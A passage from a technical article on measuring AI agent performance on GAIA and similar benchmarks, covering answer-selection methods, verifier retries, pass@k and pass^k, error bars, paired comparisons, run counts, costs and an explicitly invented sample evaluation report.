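Zhao and colleagues compared this with other methods on 64 GAIA validation questions that need web search but no images or files. Another model marked the answers. The last row of the table follows from their figures for how often each method chose correctly when at least one of the four answers was right:

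| How the final answer was chosen | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49 of 64 (76.6%) | 57 of 64 (89.1%) |
| Majority vote | 50 (78.1%) | 60 (93.8%) |
| Highest stated confidence | 48 (75.0%) | 62 (96.9%) |
| Weighted vote | 49 (76.6%) | 62 (96.9%) |
| Model reads all four and writes an answer | 51 (79.7%) | 61 (95.3%) |
| Separate checks (FineVerify) | 52 (81.3%) | 61 (95.3%) |
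| Any of the four correct (pass@4) | 58 (90.6%) | 63 (98.4%) |

For GPT-5-mini, three extra attempts produced correct answers to nine more questions, and the best selection method gained three of them. Choosing by confidence lost one question. For Gemini 3 Flash, choosing by confidence gained five of a possible six, so a method that fails with one model may work well with another.

These differences are small. If FineVerify changed the result on only three GPT-5-mini questions, all for the better, chance alone would make all three changes go the same way a quarter of the time. The evidence for separate checks is stronger across all four of the paper's benchmarks, which total 564 questions. GPT-5-mini scored 59.2% on a single attempt, 60.1% with majority voting and 67.4% with separate checks.

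Checking each requirement separately may help because a wrong answer often meets most of them. In a small sample of wrong answers from another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini found support for 43% of the requirements and Gemini 3 Flash for 81%. Such an answer can easily look convincing overall, but the individual checks show where it fails.

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, majority voting left both small agents 24 to 25 points below their pass@8. Selection methods fall short of the ceiling on other benchmarks too:

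- **Hard web searches.** In *LoHoSearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.3% on a single attempt and 38.3% on pass@16. Choosing by confidence among the 16 answers gave 24.6%, the best of three methods and about half of the possible gain.
- **Coding and tool use.** *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that pass@k kept rising up to 16 attempts, but neither voting, the models' own judgments nor GPT-5 as an outside judge closed the gap to it.

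### Checking an answer and trying again

Pass@3 is the highest accuracy a method can reach by choosing among three existing answers. A method that writes a new answer after reading all three, or that gives the agent criticism and has it try again, can produce a correct answer that none of the attempts contained, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), a checker called DeepVerifier reviewed the GAIA answers of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave it feedback over several rounds. Accuracy rose from about 52% to 59%, with a peak of 60.1%. It typically peaked in the early rounds because the checker sometimes rejected correct answers. This method would work on a new question because it runs without the answer key, which the pass@2 version of Agent KB used to decide what to retry.

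*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* gives a formula for when such a check helps. Suppose an agent is right with probability p. The checker flags a share c of its errors, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The checker also flags a share f of the correct answers, and the agent spoils a share b of those. The check raises accuracy only if:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

The Leni team measured these rates for its spreadsheet checker. On 397 tasks, the checker caught 8 of 40 errors and raised no false alarms, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. With p at about 90%, these repairs added 1.5 points. If the checker had also flagged 5% of correct results and the agent had spoiled half of those, the loss of about 2.2 points would have outweighed the gain. A checker that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers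 to spoil.

The checker may also need to be independent of the agent. When the Leni team replaced its small trained checker with the model that had made the spreadsheets, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This result comes from one run by the company that sells the product, and it does not show whether the original checker did better because it was independent or because it was specially trained.

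### What training can do with the gap

Training can make an agent more likely to succeed on its first attempt, whereas selection leaves the agent unchanged and requires several attempts at every question. The clearest recent example of such training comes from business tasks, not GAIA. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, bank IT support and consulting. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a company's systems, and a program checks the resulting records.

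The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 187 other tasks. The model tried each task eight times, and training made the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts had the same result, there was nothing to compare, so the software replaced the task. The team had also removed tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved. The training therefore concentrated on tasks with mixed results, which cause the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

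Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on the benchmark, compared the model before and after training, with 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in bank support. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. They conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

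That is probably right, although flat pass@k scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If training raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 70%, pass@5 rises only from 96.9% to 99.8%, while pass^5 rises from 3.1% to 16.8%. The original model's pass@20 was already 89%, which left little room for improvement. The average also hides losses, since the success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

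The results also illustrate the paper's warning that pass@k does not limit what training can achieve. The original model failed 54 tasks on all 20 attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those at least once. Some of this is luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a task will fail it 20 times in a row 36% of the time. Still, after training, a model may be able to solve tasks it had failed on all 20 attempts, and may remain unreliable on tasks it had solved at least once.

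### Matching the score to the use

Retries are most useful when they cost little to run, have no lasting side effects and produce results that someone can check. When an agent changes real records, a wrong first attempt may do damage that a second attempt cannot undo.

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the software restores the original records before every attempt. A real company cannot do that after an agent refunds the wrong customer, so pass@20 on these tasks includes retries the company could not make. Of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 43% left extra, unintended changes in the records. In 67%, the agent had used a tool that changes records, finished normally and received no error from its last tool call. Someone watching only for crashes and error messages would have missed those failures.

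The choice of score also changes which model looks best:

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 of 507 (93.9%) | 68 of 507 (13.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 of 507 (79.1%) | 241 of 507 (47.5%) |

Li and colleagues give Kimi-K3's pass^20 as 17.6% because they use the formula (c/n)^k, which overestimates pass^k on average. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if a company could test every result and discard the failures. Claude Opus 5 is the better choice for unsupervised work across all five business areas, although Kimi-K3 had a higher pass@1 on the travel booking tasks (61.8% versus 50.0%).

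For common uses, the scores that fit are:

| Use | After a wrong attempt | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code with thorough tests | The tests reject it and the agent tries again | Pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| Asking a factual question once | The user may act on a wrong answer | Pass@1 |
| Asking a factual question with a vote or checker | The method may still submit a wrong answer | Accuracy of the submitted answer |
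| Changing bookings, payments or access rights | The damage may be permanent or go unnoticed | Pass@1 for one request, pass^k for k similar requests, and the rate of harmful errors |

A developer can measure the pass@1 and pass^3 of a vote or a checker by running the whole procedure several times and counting each run as one attempt.

Pass^k counts a refusal and a wrong payment equally as failures, so applications where an agent can do harm need a separate count of harmful errors. GAIA cannot provide that count because its questions only require the agent to find information.

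## Error bars, the number of runs and a complete GAIA report

A GAIA score is uncertain because an agent's results vary between attempts at the same question, and because the validation set's 165 questions are a small sample of everything people might ask an assistant. The second reason matters only when a claim extends beyond those 165 questions. For example, it applies to the claim that an agent is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind, which include those GAIA's annotators could have written instead, but not to the claim that it is right 60% of the time on the validation set.

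*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both is usually the same number, but the error bars differ. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

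### The variance of a score

Suppose an agent attempts each of M questions N times, and its chance of success on a given question is p. The average of its N results on that question has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The score is the average over M questions, so its variance is:

within-question variance / (N × M)

The within-question variance is the average of p(1 − p), as before. If the claim concerns only these M questions, this is the only source of variance in the score, and enough runs can make its contribution as small as needed.

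If the questions stand for a larger population, then luck also affects which questions ended up in the benchmark. With a between-question variance of B, the average of M randomly chosen success probabilities has a variance of B/M. The two sources of luck are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the score = between-question variance / M + within-question variance / (N × M)

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

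With a single run, the standard error doesn't depend on how the variance divides between the two terms, because they add up to accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For an agent that scores 60% on 165 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 165), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 7.5 points either side. With more runs, the standard error does depend on the split. The table assumes a between-question variance of 0.16 and a within-question variance of 0.08, so two attempts at the same question disagree 16% of the time, which is well inside the range for the models Princeton tested.

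| Runs | Standard error for these 165 questions | Standard error for questions like them | Standard error if every attempt counts as a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 3.1 points | 0 |

Five runs more than halve the uncertainty about an agent's score on the 165 questions but barely change the uncertainty about how it would do on others. A developer can therefore learn a lot from repeated runs about whether one agent beats another on GAIA, but much less about how often an agent will satisfy users.

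The wider interval still understates the uncertainty, because it treats GAIA's questions as a random sample from some population. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Annotators wrote GAIA's questions to have short, stable answers, but most requests to an assistant don't have such answers. Neither interval accounts for leaked answers or for agents tuned on the same questions.

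GAIA's validation and test sets are two samples of similar questions, so comparing a system's scores on them gives a rough check for tuning or leaks. JoyAgent-JDGenie scored 75.2% on the validation set and 67.1% on the test set. The standard error of that difference is about 4.3 points, so a gap of eight points or more would arise by chance about 6% of the time. This suggests tuning or leaks but does not prove either.

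### Attempts are not new questions

The last column of the table shows the result of a common mistake, which is to calculate the standard error as √(0.24/495), counting all 495 rows from three runs. The result is too small for a claim about questions like these, because extra attempts add no new questions, and too large for a claim about these particular questions, because it includes differences in difficulty that do not change from run to run.

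Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the first error with simulated data. They created 20 tasks, drew a random success probability between 0 and 1 for each, and simulated 20 attempts per task. The average score was 48.25%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct value for the wider population was 0.073, nearly three times as large. With 100 attempts per task, the same faulty calculation would have given about 0.011, even though there would still have been only 20 tasks.

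The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the 165 questions' success rates divided by √165, where a question's success rate is the share of its attempts that succeeded. This includes both terms of the formula, because each success rate already reflects the question's difficulty and the luck of the attempts.

For the 165 questions alone, the standard error of pass@1 is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r)/(N − 1) over all questions, divided by 165, where r is the share of a question's N runs that succeed. Dividing by N − 1 rather than N corrects for r being only an estimate of p, the question's true success rate. The formula fails when N = 1, because one failed run could mean either a hard question or bad luck.

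Regression models can sometimes do better than simple averages. Keller and colleagues use one that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On data from 22 models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it required more assumptions. It also separated the two kinds of variance. The models averaged about 83% on both a reasoning task about small tables and one about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables.

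### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Suppose two agents each make one run through the validation set. Agent A gets 104 questions right and agent B gets 99, a lead of three percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 3.8 points. If the two agents had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.8² + 3.8²), or 5.4 points.

They answered the same questions, however, and a question that defeats both cannot favour either. A paired comparison therefore looks at each question separately:

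| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 90 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 9 | 52 |

Only the 23 questions on which the agents disagree affect the lead. The standard deviation of the question-by-question differences gives a standard error of 2.9 points, about half the unpaired value. The lead is still only about one standard error. If each agent were equally likely to be the correct one on each of those 23 questions, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur about 40% of the time.

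With several runs, the same method subtracts B's share of successes from A's on each question, then treats the 165 differences like the shares in the previous calculation. Pairing helps most when the two agents tend to fail the same questions, as two versions of one agent usually do.

Milletarì and Kundu use pairing to compare the Qwen model before and after training. Its score on 104 travel booking tasks rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. They report a standard error of only 1.1 points for the 9.3-point gain, and pairing is only part of the reason it is so small. The published figures imply that random variation between attempts would alone produce an error of about 1.1 points, so the reported error seems to leave out how much the benefit of training varies from task to task. It therefore covers uncertainty about the gain on these 104 tasks but not on similar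 ones, which the standard errors of the two separate scores do take into account.

The improvement holds under the stricter reading. The success rate rose on 62 tasks, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 18. If training were equally likely to help or harm a task, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 10,000.

### What a one-point lead on the leaderboard means

In April 2026, Steel.dev's GAIA leaderboard tracker showed two entries tied for first on the test set at 92.36%, or 278 of 301 questions. The CustomGPT.ai entry reached 93.36% in June, or 281 questions. Without pairing the results by question, the standard error of this 1-point lead is 2.1 points, about twice the lead.

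Only the people who run the leaderboard can do the paired comparison, because the answer key is secret. But the totals limit what it could show. The new leader failed 20 questions and each April leader failed 23. In the case most favourable to the new leader, an April leader failed the same 20 questions and three more. The two would then disagree on three questions, all in the new leader's favour, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. If they had no failures in common, they would disagree on 43 questions, split 23 to 20, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four.

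Six disagreements that all favour the same agent would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and five about 6%. Two single submissions to the test set that are fewer than six questions apart therefore cannot differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The CustomGPT.ai entry was five questions ahead of April's third place and six ahead of its fourth. Even the six-question lead would be significant only if the leader had solved every question the other agent solved.

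An entry may be the best of several runs or versions, which further weakens the evidence. A single score also has a wide margin of error. For 281 correct out of 301 (93.4%), the 95% interval runs from about 90.0% to 95.7%. It extends further below the score than above it because the score is close to 100%.

### How many runs to make

Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs an experiment needs from the results of their coding agents. If σ is the standard deviation of one agent's run scores and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs at least this many runs:

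2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The first three columns of results use the smallest, median and largest spreads that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, while the last adapts the median to GAIA:

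| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points | Median adapted to 165 questions (σ = 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 | 51 | 108 |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 | 13 | 27 |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The original numbers need adapting because they come from 500 coding tasks. If the within-question variance were the same, run scores on 165 questions would have a standard deviation √(500/165) times as large, so each comparison would need about three times as many runs. GAIA agents may also be more or less consistent than coding agents. Princeton's results imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.8 for GPT-5.5. Detecting a two-point difference would take 12 runs between two agents as consistent as Opus 4.5, and 30 between two as consistent as GPT-5.5.

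The entries of one run are slightly misleading because the formula assumes that σ is already known, and a developer with one run of a new agent cannot measure it. An 80% chance of success also means that one experiment in five misses a real difference. For a two-point gap at the median spread, raising that chance to 95% takes 15 runs instead of nine.

These runs mainly establish which agent is better on the benchmark's own questions. Suppose one agent's advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even after unlimited runs on 165 questions, the estimate of its average advantage on similar questions would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so a measured lead of two points could easily disappear on new ones.

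Very small differences are therefore rarely worth trying to detect on GAIA. Five runs seem a reasonable minimum for a published result. They give better estimates of pass@3 and pass^3 than three runs would, and are enough to detect a difference of about five points at the adapted spread.

### Spending attempts where they help

Running every question the same number of times is wasteful when an agent always solves some questions and never solves others. A program can instead decide after each attempt which question to try next.

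Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested this on 27 GAIA questions with the small model GPT-5.4-nano and web search. They wanted to know on how many questions the agent's true pass rate was above 90%. Their program works in four steps:

1. For each question, it keeps a probability distribution over the agent's possible pass rates.
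2. It calculates how much one more attempt at each question would be expected to reduce the uncertainty in the total count.
3. It runs the agent on the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. It updates that question's distribution with the result and starts again.

Suppose all pass rates are equally likely before any attempts. After five successes in five attempts, there is a 47% chance that the true pass rate is above 90%, so more attempts are useful. After two successes in five, the chance is about 0.1%, and the program can move on to another question. Calling an agent reliable on even one question takes a lot of evidence, since 15 successes in 15 attempts raise the chance only to 81%.

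Across its two agent benchmarks, the program needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts on average than equal allocation to reach the same accuracy. On GAIA, the reduction ranged from 40% to 67% when Kher and colleagues varied the 90% threshold.

The agent passed 17 of the 27 questions in a single run, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six. The two numbers differ because a question with a 60% pass rate is still more likely than not to be passed in a single run. The single run's score of 63% was also above the estimated average pass rate of 54%, but that gap is only two to three questions and could easily be luck. One run is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard. On a set of 15 simulated household tasks, an agent failed four in one run but completed two of those four in at least ten of 15 attempts.

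Kher and colleagues' method needs some changes for a GAIA report because it targets the number of dependable questions rather than pass@1. For pass@1, extra attempts should go mainly to questions with mixed results, where p(1 − p) is largest. The score must then be the average of the questions' success rates, since a plain average of all attempts would give the mixed questions too much weight. The counting formulas for pass@3 and pass^3 still require at least three attempts at every question.

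Stopping early is safe only if the analysis accounts for it. A developer who runs an ordinary significance test after each of five runs, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Kher and colleagues' probability distributions remain valid when earlier results determine the next attempt. A developer who doesn't use such a method should fix the number of runs in advance.

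### What a run costs

The most useful public prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs agents from different developers in one testing system. Its *GAIA Benchmark* page lists what 23 agents each cost for a single run through the 165 validation questions. Prices range from $4.97 for an agent with DeepSeek V3, which scored 36.4%, to $1,686.07 for one with Claude Opus 4, which scored 57.6%. These are 2025 models, and the team has paused adding new ones, according to the *HAL* site, so the prices show how widely costs vary but are not a guide to current costs.

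More expensive agents often score only slightly higher. The agent with the highest score, Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning effort, answered 107 questions correctly for $665.89. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with high reasoning effort and the same scaffold, answered 106 correctly for $122.49. Five runs of each would cost about $3,300 and $600 respectively, and would be very unlikely to show which is better if the true difference is one question.

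For a two-point difference, the adapted table suggests making 27 runs with each of two agents. Those 54 runs would cost about $6,600 at the Sonnet agent's price and $36,000 at the Opus agent's. For comparison, the whole study in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts.

Every GAIA agent on the page has only one run, partly to keep costs down. This affects one of the project's best-known findings, that more reasoning effort often fails to help. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, chance would produce a similar result, because accuracy would fall in about half of the comparisons and tie in a few. The finding is decent evidence against a large general benefit, but weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

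Dollar costs also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A report should give token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices. It should also state which company served the model and when the runs took place, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

A report needs raw counts because a percentage can hide a missing question. The GAIA page lists GPT-5's score as 62.80%, which does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 165. Its level scores correspond to 39, 54 and 10 correct answers, and their total of 103 is 62.80% of 164, so one question seems to have been left out. Counting it as a failure lowers the score only slightly, to 62.4%, but readers could not have found the omission from the overall score alone.

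### A complete report from raw counts

The following report is invented, but its calculations are real. An agent makes five runs through the validation set. The first table gives the number of questions at each level that it solved zero to five times:

| Level | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 35 | 53 |
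| Level 2 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 42 | 86 |
| Level 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| Total | 31 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 84 | 165 |

The agent succeeded in 560 of 825 scored attempts, so its pass@1 is 67.9%. For pass@3, under the counting formula, a question scores 0.6 with one success, 0.9 with two and 1 with three or more. The total is 10 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 + 115, or 129.1 of 165. For pass^3, a question scores 0.1 with three successes, 0.4 with four and 1 with five, and the total is 92.8 of 165.

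| Level | Pass@1 | 95% interval for similar questions | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 80.8% | 71.8–89.7% | 88.7% | 71.1% |
| Level 2 | 67.4% | 59.0–75.8% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Level 3 | 43.1% | 26.6–59.6% | 56.2% | 30.8% |
| All | 67.9% | 61.8–74.0% | 78.2% | 56.2% |

For the 165 questions alone, the interval for the overall pass@1 is much narrower, 66.0% to 69.7%. The report should include both intervals and label each one. It also needs intervals for pass@3 and pass^3, which can be calculated the same way, using each question's pass@3 or pass^3 value instead of its success rate. For similar questions in general, the overall intervals are 72.3% to 84.2% for pass@3 and 49.2% to 63.3% for pass^3.

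The rest of the report describes how the developer obtained these results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, provider, settings, scaffold version and tools |
| Dates | 2 to 9 November 2026, one run every one or two days |
| Run scores | 117, 113, 112, 110 and 108 of 165 |
| Best and worst run | 70.9% and 65.5% |
| Marker | Official GAIA scoring program, no model judge |
| Limits | 20 minutes and 60 tool calls per question |
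| Timeouts | 19 attempts, counted as wrong |
| Faults in the tester's setup | 14 attempts, rerun without looking at the answers |
| Attempts never scored | 0 |
| Possible leaks | Known answer pages appeared in 9 attempts, of which 8 were correct |
| Pass@1 with those 9 counted as wrong | 66.9% |
| Earlier tests | 4 other configurations tried on the same questions |
| Cost | $638 for 839 attempts, or $0.76 each, and 412 million tokens |
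| Records | Results for every question and run, shared without the answers |

A developer could have reported a score of 70.9% for this agent by choosing its best run, or 78.2% by using pass@3. A user who asks each question once can expect correct answers to about 68% of them. The agent solved 84 questions in every run, solved 50 in some runs but not others, and never solved the remaining 31.

A report can easily leave out the line about earlier tests. Five fresh runs remove any luck that helped this configuration beat the others, but not the effect of any tuning to the questions. A single submission to the test set would be a useful extra check.

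### Existing leaderboards as evaluation cards

Developers sometimes call a short standard summary of this kind an evaluation card. The three leaderboards closest to GAIA already work as partial ones:

| Item | GAIA leaderboard | HAL's GAIA page | Gaia2 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measure of uncertainty | No | Lowest and highest run, if there are several | A ± value for each category |
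| Breakdown | Three levels | Three levels | Seven capabilities |
| Pass@3 and pass^3 | No | No | No |
| Cost | No | Yes | No |
| Count of faults and timeouts | No | No | No |
| Records of attempts | Optional in the submission | Yes | Yes |

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the successor to GAIA, tests agents on a simulated smartphone where messages arrive and orders change while the agent is still working. The benchmark has 1,120 tasks, 160 for each of seven capabilities, and the researchers ran each task three times. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* prints a ± value after every capability score, a clear improvement on GAIA's percentages, which have no error bars.

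It does not define the ± values, however, and they seem to come from at least three different calculations. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 69.2 ± 2.1% on tasks that require many actions. The formula √(0.692 × 0.308 / 480) gives 2.1 points, so the calculation apparently treated three attempts at 160 tasks as 480 separate tasks. If the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks, its true standard error is between 2.1 and 3.7 points, and close to the upper end if the three attempts at each task usually agree.

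Grok-4's 57.5 ± 3.9% on search tasks fits a standard error calculated from 160 attempts, although the leaderboard lists three runs. The open model GPT-OSS 120B's 8.3 ± 0.2% on ambiguous tasks may come from a third method, which calculates the standard error from the spread between runs. Three runs with 13, 13 and 14 successes would give that average and a standard error of 0.2 points. Froger and colleagues report the same score as 8.3 ± 1.3%. Comparing the leaderboard's error bars directly would therefore make GPT-OSS's result look far more precise than Grok-4's.

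The spread of only three run totals is itself very noisy. In a separate experiment with pairs of models, Froger and colleagues do define their ± values as standard errors over three runs, and these range from 0.7 to 2.9 points.

The error bar for GPT-5's score of 0.0 ± 0.0% on time-sensitive tasks understates the uncertainty. The formula always gives an error of zero when every attempt fails, but failing all 160 tasks is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% on similar tasks.

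Grok-4's results also show why a report should mention API failures. The model scored 57.5% on search tasks but only 8.8% on tasks that require many actions. Froger and colleagues mention that xAI's API often returned empty responses, which made the results vary a lot. The leaderboard does not mention these empty responses, so a reader cannot tell how much of the low score was due to the agent. Meta does publish the records of the attempts, and anyone willing to work through them could count the empty responses and recalculate every error bar.
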